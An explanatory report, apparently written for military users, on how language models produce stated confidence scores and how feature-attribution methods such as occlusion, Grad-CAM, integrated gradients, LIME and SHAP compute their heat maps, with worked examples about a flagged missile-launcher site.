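Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are their probabilities. The model computes each probability from the prompt and the tokens already written. For "mobile launcher" the average is −0.164, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.85 per token. This measures how likely the model was to write those words, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. If the model might also have written "missile launcher", the two phrases split the probability, even though an analyst would treat them as the same answer.

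Another method is to run the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the same answer comes back. If eight runs out of ten give "launcher", the agreement is 0.8. Differences in wording affect this score less, but the method takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake in every run still gets an agreement of 1.0.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes when asked how confident it is. It is often the only one of these measures that a buyer can get from a single run, because many vendors do not provide token probabilities for their commercial models. An audit log field called "confidence" could contain any of the three.

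A language model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57.2% correctly but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554, where 0.5 is chance). A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens did better (0.701). Cacioli also ran each question ten times and counted the correct answers. That count separated right from wrong almost perfectly (0.999), but an operator in the field could not use it because computing it requires the answer key.

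### Tools for looking inside

A language model computes a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. A mechanism called attention carries information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from these activations. Cacioli trained probes to predict whether Gemma's answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.619 to 0.837 depending on the layer and token. The activations therefore held far more information about correctness than the stated numbers did. But a probe can read information that the model never uses, so researchers also need interventions to test whether it does.

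In activation steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. To get a direction for confidence, they collect the activations from answers with high stated confidence, $H$, and low stated confidence, $L$, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \mu(H) - \mu(L), \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

Here $r$ is the original activation, $\tilde{r}$ is the altered activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. If adding $v$ raises the stated confidence and subtracting $v$ lowers it, the model's output depends on activity in the direction of $v$.

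Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Researchers usually damage the input so that the output changes, then restore a single activation from the undamaged run. If the original output returns, that activation carried information the output depended on.

### How Gemma 3 arrives at a rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) applied these tools to Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the model Cacioli tested. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. Their prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma then wrote the class without any reasoning.

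The line break matters because it comes after the answer but before the instructions. A token cannot draw on later ones, so Gemma's computation there cannot depend on the request for a rating. If Gemma computed its confidence only when asked, tampering with the line break should have no particular effect on the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's stated confidence by altering its internal activations. They built a steering direction from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction did not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested it on 200 other questions. Adding the direction at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, but only in later layers, around 30 to 35. It had no effect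 at the token right after the line break or at the token just before the answer.

In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages over other answers lowered the model's confidence rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation of the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the neighbouring token recovered none.

The line-break activation might still have carried the content of the answer rather than a judgement of it. To check, the researchers swapped these activations between questions without changing the text of the prompts. An activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activation carried information about confidence that affected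 the rating even when moved to an unrelated question.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how information reached the rating, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect occurred in earlier layers. The information therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. However, each of these blocks left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from line break to colon had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the hundred or so tokens of instructions.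 The researchers describe the route through the line break as dominant but not exclusive.

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence (the share of the differences between ratings that a fitted formula can predict). Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than reading its confidence off the token probabilities.

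This is good evidence that the rating is more than a verbal habit, but not that it is accurate. Gemma got 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 on the same kind of question. So the extra 38% did not make stated confidence better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of that 38% may reflect things that have little to do with correctness, such as how familiar the topic is.

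The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller Chinese model, and for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They mostly held for Magistral Small 24B, a French model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Magistral, replacing the line-break activation with an average did not disrupt the confidence rating. Probes suggested that this was because the same information was also present throughout the last part of the reasoning.

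### Does the signal follow accuracy?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two directions inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find a direction for accuracy, they had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. To find a direction for stated confidence, they asked for a rating without an answer and trained a second probe to predict it. They then measured the angle between the two directions by its cosine:

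$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the activations predicted the model's accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.80. But the direction that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the direction that predicted the model's stated confidence, and the cosine between them stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

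Two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal, so this result alone shows only that there is no special connection. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe predicting the stated confidence still explained 96 to 99% as much variance as before.

Miao and Ungar found a stronger effect when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Here they found the directions by subtracting averages, as in steering. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, and −0.63 when the prompt asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written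 any reasoning. The result does show that changing the instructions can reverse the relation between the two directions, at least in this model.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When a model gave a wrong answer a high rating, the researchers replaced that answer in the prompt with the correct one and kept the cases in which confidence fell sharply. As a signal of stated confidence, they used the average logit of high numbers such as 85 and 90 minus that of low numbers such as 10 and 15.

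They then estimated how much each connection between the models' components contributed to this signal. A circuit of 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of the signal. Removing those connections from the full network cut the signal by 74 to 79%. Most of the circuit was in the middle and later layers, and its components were largely the same across different sets of questions.

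The circuit responded to whether the answer was the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it was true. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced this with the true answer, "politician", a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and an unrelated one, "board game". Over many such questions, the signal fell by 8.50 with the true answer, 7.71 with a plausible wrong one and 8.68 with an unrelated one. This finding does not describe every rating the models give, because the researchers had selected cases in which the true answer lowered confidence. In cases where the true answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different.

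| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 to 27 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion | mainly 3 billion |
| When the model gives its rating | After its answer | Before solving, or without solving | After its answer |
| Questions behind the main result | Trivia, with high and low ratings | Mathematics and general knowledge | Wrong answers with high ratings |
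| Main finding | A signal forms after the answer, before the request | Directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly orthogonal | A small circuit raises confidence in wrong answers |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Miao and Ungar measured a forecast of success made before the model answered, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that Gemma evaluates a finished answer. Zhao and colleagues examined the last token of the prompt, where the model turns whatever it has computed into a number. A model could form a meaningful signal after its answer, and later components could then raise the number. None of these studies tested for both in a single model.

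Researchers disagree about how closely a model's stated confidence tracks correctness. Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a default towards high confidence that barely depends on whether the answer is correct. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.71 and Qwen 2.5 7B only 0.65. But both descriptions could be right about the same model, because a stated score can come from a real self-evaluation and still be a poor guide to accuracy. For example, a student who guesses an exam mark from how familiar the topics felt is assessing the exam, but the guess may still be far off.

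### Low calibration error, lost discrimination

Both critical studies used their findings to improve calibration. Miao and Ungar used a probe to predict the model's accuracy on each mathematics question, then steered the stated confidence towards that value. The ECE of Mistral-7B fell from 35.1% to 3.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.0% to 10.7%. Because the target varied by question, the method should preserve or even improve discrimination, but they report no AUROC to confirm this.

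The same technique can also make the stated confidence meaningless. When Mistral was steered with the same strength on every mathematics question, its average stated confidence ranged from 23% to 99%, depending on the strength chosen. These differences were unrelated to its ability to solve the problems.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of the ten most important components with the same average for every question. On one set of questions, this cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, which looks like nearly perfect calibration. The change removed the excess confidence, but the Brier scores suggest that it also made the ratings less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Milder steering gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The answers were the same in both cases, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was too, and the milder version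 almost certainly had higher resolution.

### Acting on confidence

A language model can also decline to answer by itself, without a threshold in the surrounding software. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in four models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its token probabilities, recorded before it was given the option to abstain, were a much better predictor of when it would abstain than the difficulty of the question was.

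Steering the activations of Gemma 3 27B showed that confidence was a cause of abstention. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when the researchers steered it towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they steered it towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra abstentions therefore did little to filter out errors, since many of the answers that Gemma withheld would have been correct.

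In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models behave as if stated confidence reflects something they use to determine whether to answer.

A model told to use a confidence threshold may not apply it. Kumaran and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given percentage. With the threshold at only 46%, it still abstained about half the time when its answer had a calibrated token probability of 0.80. Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%, but it followed a reworded version of the same instruction. An officer who writes "report only if you are at least 90% sure" into a prompt therefore can't be sure that the system will apply a 90% standard.

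### Training a model to rate its answers

Developers can reward a model for stating confidence that matches its results. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, built on a reward of 1 minus the Brier score of a rating. If the model states a confidence of $p$ and the answer has a chance $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2.$$

The model's rating cannot change the middle term, so the model does best by stating $p = q$. Finlay and colleagues asked for one rating before the reasoning and another after the answer. They trained the first rating to match the share of correct answers over several attempts at the question, and the second to match whether that attempt was correct.

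The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of a rival method in which the model gives a single rating before its reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.833 | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.166 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 |
| CALIBER | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 |

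The two trained methods have equally good ECE, but CALIBER's ratings contained information about which answers were wrong, while CoCA-lite's contained almost none. A model that wrote "83%" after every answer would have a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172 ≈ 0.142, almost exactly the same as CoCA-lite's. The top row shows that rewarding correct answers, a common way to train reasoning models, left the stated confidence close to useless here.

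The improvement partly carried over to other kinds of question. After CALIBER training, the same model had an ECE of 0.025 on difficult science questions. On obscure factual questions, it answered only about 5% correctly and its confidence ratings were far too high, giving an ECE of 0.399. Training had taught the model to rate itself on problems of moderate difficulty.

Cacioli's results from training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma depended heavily on the training examples. The planned version left out questions the model usually got wrong. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second, unplanned version included every question and raised the AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the gain did not come from practice with the format. The model trained on the second version wrote either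 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so its ratings were informative but about 18 percentage points too extreme. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

### Frontier models in 2026

Experiments on how a model produces its stated confidence require access to the model's activations, which outside researchers do not have for the leading commercial models. For those models, they can only compare the stated confidence with whether the answers were correct.

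*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 76.0% of the time, and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right 82.7% of the time. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344 and was right 55.3% of the time. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the closest of these tests to image analysis, tested whether models could spot AI-generated portraits. Most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The best models from July were close to calibrated. On average, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was 0.1 points too high and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. These two models also had the lowest Brier scores, 0.073 and 0.070, so they did not get close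 to calibrated by stating the same average confidence for every image.

GPT-5.6-sol was much less well calibrated on another task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence score between 90 and 100, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. A supplier who had tested GPT-5.6-sol only on portraits would have reported excellent calibration, but an analyst using it to search through documents would have received confidence scores that averaged about 16 points too high.

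Confidence scores can also be useful for ranking even when they are unreliable as probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit, and its ratings distinguished those it settled from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714. An intelligence unit could use ratings of that quality to decide which assessments to check first, even if assessments rated 80% were not correct 80% of the time.

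The wording of the prompt also affects calibration in commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judged whether other texts were faithful to their sources. Prompts that spelled out what each range of numbers means, such as 95 to 100 for "absolutely certain", improved calibration in every model. A military user who changes the prompt after the acceptance tests may therefore change the calibration, even if the model and the data stay the same. None of these tests used intelligence reports or reconnaissance images, so a commander cannot use them to judge how far to trust a "90%" from a language model in a system such as Maven.

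## How do feature-attribution methods produce their scores?

Feature-attribution methods are meant to show which parts of an input a model relied on, such as whether the classifier used the launch tube or the gravel beside the vehicle. A confidence score of 0.91 doesn't show this, even if it is well calibrated. Each method takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, which may be pixels, image patches, words or database fields, and returns one number for each feature. Methods compute these numbers differently, so the same patch can be bright on one heat map and dark on another even if neither program has an error.

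*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "explainable AI" to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran four years of research from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, reported that the programme looked at two uses: supporting analysts and recording the actions of autonomous unmanned systems.

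### Covering part of the image

Painting over the launch tube and running the image through the classifier again is an example of occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this systematically by moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. The score of a patch $p$ is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}).$$

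If covering the tube with a grey square lowers the launcher score from 0.91 to 0.30, and the rest of the image stays the same, the tube gets an attribution score of 0.61, the size of the drop.

In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face changed the network's label to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In another, the lettering on a car produced the strongest response in a late layer, but covering a wheel changed the output most.

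Occlusion only requires running the model and reading its output, so a buyer could use it on a system whose supplier keeps the weights secret. It takes one run for each position of the square, and the results depend on the square's size and colour. A small square may leave enough of the tube visible for the classifier to recognise it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That is reasonable for choosing an illustration, but a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

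### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel and ignored the sign:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

One gradient-based method gives a pixel a high score if a small change to it would have a large effect on the output. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so the method calculates three results and keeps the largest. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, which makes the method much faster than occlusion. It normally requires access to the network's weights.

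A feature can contribute a lot to the output and still have a tiny gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of a model with one input, $x$, and the output $1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. If $x$ were the visible share of the launch tube, a fully visible tube would get a score near zero because it had already brought the output close to its maximum.

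Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of activations that are high where the filter responded. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

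$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

Here $y$ is the label's logit and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The map $L$ is bright in areas that activated filters which, on average over the image, push the logit up. Computing it requires the network's activations and gradients.

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to fit the photograph, so a smooth glow along a launch tube may come from only a handful of cells. The method also sets negative results to zero, so a patch that lowered the launcher logit looks the same as one that had no effect. Because each filter's weight is an average across the image, a filter whose activity raises the logit on the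 left and lowers it equally on the right gets a weight of zero and does not contribute to the map.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat gradients by measuring them along a path. The path starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and runs in a straight line to the real input:

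$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A feature's integrated-gradients score is its share of the difference between the output for a baseline and the output for the real input, when all features change together in proportion. For an image, the program can start from a black baseline and brighten it to the original in 20 to 300 steps. It computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. For the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$, raising $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.993, the whole rise in the output.

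Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black as the natural baseline for recognising objects, since the classifier's output for a black image is close to zero. But a pixel that is black in the photograph does not change along the path, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and the pixel's score are both zero. A black launch tube would be missing from the heat map even if the label depended on it. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. With a blurred baseline, the scores instead divide up what the sharp detail added to the output.

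The case for integrated gradients rests mainly on axioms, properties that its inventors thought any good attribution should have. They relied on axioms because experiments could not show whether a questionable score came from the attribution method or from the model's own behavior. One axiom is that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and give four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. These proofs help someone who already wants scores with those properties, but they don't establish that such scores meet an investigator's needs.

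### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple formula to the behaviour of a complicated model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed it with some funding from the US Office of Naval Research. For an image, the program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for the formula

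$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

that best predicts the classifier's outputs, where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The best formula has the smallest weighted error,

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the copy and $D(z)$ is the copy's distance from the original. Copies close to the original count most, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls off. The score of a patch is its coefficient $w_i$, the amount that its presence adds in this approximation. To keep the explanation readable, the program limits the number of patches in the formula.

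LIME works without access to the inside of the model, but it has to run the model many times. In 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one output of Inception, a Google image network. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases in which the explanation could be poor. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out patches cannot reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. The same could be true of haze or sensor noise in a satellite image. If the model's behaviour is far from additive even near the original image, there may be no formula of this kind that describes it well. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result. An audit log could store that figure next to the scores.

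### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, the players are features and the payoff is the output. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

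$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already present, and $v(S)$ is the output with only those features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features, which means more than a million combinations for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of ways to approximate the result. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of combinations and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but with the weights

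$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. With these weights, and with all combinations included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP only needs to run the model. Deep SHAP is faster for neural networks, but it works backwards through the layers and so needs access to them. Sampling brings in chance. Martens and colleagues give the example of two SHAP runs on the same case that start from different random numbers and list different features as important.

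Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder, since most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output among cases that share the known feature values. To simplify the computation, they allow the assumption that features are independent, which lets a program fill in the missing values from other cases without checking whether those cases match the known ones.

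The two versions of SHAP can give quite different scores. Suppose a model flags sites by vehicle shape alone. Half the sites in the data have a launcher-shaped vehicle, and exactly those sites are near a military base. The average output is 0.5 and a flagged site has an output of 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between shape and nearness to a base. Under the original definition, each feature gets 0.25, even though the model ignores nearness, because knowing either feature is enough to know the other. Under the independence assumption, shape gets 0.5 and nearness gets 0.

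Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which version of SHAP to use. Critics of the original definition argue that it confuses association with causation, while critics of the independence assumption object that it tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a launcher far from any base. For an investigator who wants to know what determined the model's output, the independence version is better because it assigns a score of zero to any feature the model doesn't use. Either version could appear in a log as "SHAP".

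### Two rules with the same log entry

Now suppose the model flags a site using two yes-or-no features, vehicle shape and nearness to a base, and both are present at a flagged site. The output is 1 for "flag" and 0 for "don't flag", and the baseline is a site with neither feature. The model might require both features, or it might flag any site that has at least one. With two features there are only two orders to average:

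| Order of adding features | Both required: shape, nearness | Either suffices: shape, nearness |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, then nearness | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Nearness, then shape | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average (Shapley values) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If a model requires both features, the one added last gets all the credit because it completes the pair. If a second model needs only one of them, the one added first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature the same score in both models, so their log entries are identical.

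An investigator might later learn that the "base" was a disused quarry. If the model requires both features, it would not have flagged the site without nearness, so the mapping error was necessary for the flag. If either feature is enough, the model would have flagged the site anyway because of the vehicle's shape. The investigator can't tell from the scores of 0.5 and 0.5 which of these happened.

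Integrated gradients give the same result. The rule that requires both features can be written as $x_1x_2$, and the rule where either suffices as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. On the straight path from the baseline, both features equal $\alpha$, so the scores for shape are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

and nearness gets the same. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$ to show how much depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a site that is already near a base. In the model that requires both features, adding the vehicle's shape now changes the output from 0 to 1, so shape gets 1 and nearness gets 0. The model and the site are the same as before. The scores now explain why the model flagged this site rather than another site near a base, whereas the earlier ones compared it with a site that had neither feature.

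| Method | Both required: shape, nearness | Either suffices: shape, nearness |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or plain gradients | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline with neither feature | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline near a base | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Occlusion does distinguish the two models, because it measures the effect of removing one feature from the actual site. But an analyst could take its zeros for the second model to mean that neither feature mattered, although removing both would reverse the decision. LIME's scores depend on $\sigma$. They are all 0.5 if the four combinations of features count equally, and they approach occlusion's scores if combinations close to the actual site count far more than the others.

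A feature can receive a positive attribution score even when removing it would raise the model's output. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, which is +1. Yet removing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee explained the scoring rule to volunteers and found that SHAP matched how the volunteers divided the credit better than rival methods did. This supports SHAP as a way to divide credit, but a reader would be wrong to infer from the fever's +1 that the sickness score would fall without the fever.

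With two features, a log could store the output for each of the four combinations, which would reveal the rule completely. But an image divided into 100 patches has about $10^{30}$ combinations, which is too many to store.

### Scores that add up

Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a property called additivity, completeness or local accuracy. The scores sum to the change in output between the baseline and the real input:

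$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the launcher score is 0.91 for the image and 0.05 for the baseline, the attribution scores sum to the difference, 0.86. Occlusion scores need not sum to the change in output. In the example above, they sum to 2 for one model and 0 for the other, although the output changes by 1 in both. Additivity is useful for checking the arithmetic, because a sum far from the change in output can reveal a bug or too few steps along the path.

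Checking that the scores add up correctly is a weak test of faithfulness, because it puts only one condition on any number of scores. A program that gave the entire 0.86 to the top-left pixel and 0 to every other pixel would pass. For a flagged site, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 add up correctly, but so do 1 and 0, or 4 and −3. Sarpong and Commey note that a method with additivity built in passes this test trivially.

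Two respectable methods can also agree on the total and the baseline but divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give the entire output of 1 to the smaller input, because it is the one that limits the output all along the path. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can combine additivity and linearity with a certain criterion of faithfulness. (Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.)

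### The output being explained

Scores also depend on which of the model's outputs the program analyses, such as a label's logit or its probability. In the launcher entry, the logits are 4.0 for "mobile launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0 for "no vehicle". Suppose that covering a tarpaulin lowers the lorry logit to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. An occlusion map of the launcher logit then gives the tarpaulin a score of 0. But the launcher probability rises from 0.909 to 0.965, so a map of the probability gives the tarpaulin a score of about −0.06, as evidence against a launcher. Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits because a label's probability can rise merely because the logits of other labels fall.

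An attribution map also depends on the label it is computed for. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked the model what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. An investigator who wants to know why a classifier chose "launcher" over "lorry" may need a map of the difference between the two labels' logits, which neither label's own map provides.

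An attribution therefore means little unless the log also stores the method, the baseline and the output being explained. The heat-map field in the launcher entry contains only "Brightest over a long tube". If the map came from occlusion of the launcher probability, then covering the tube with the baseline colour lowered that probability more than covering any other part of the image did. If it came from Grad-CAM, then filters that tend to raise the launcher logit responded there, but the effect of covering the tube was not tested.

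## Do attribution scores identify what caused the output?

Nobody has a list of what actually determined a trained network's output, so researchers can only check a heat map indirectly. They damage the network and see whether the map changes, or damage the image and see whether the output changes. More recently, they have compared attribution scores with the effects of changing features inside a model. All of these tests have known weaknesses, and an attribution method that passes one can fail another.

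### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this minimal requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and drew a new map for the same image after each step.

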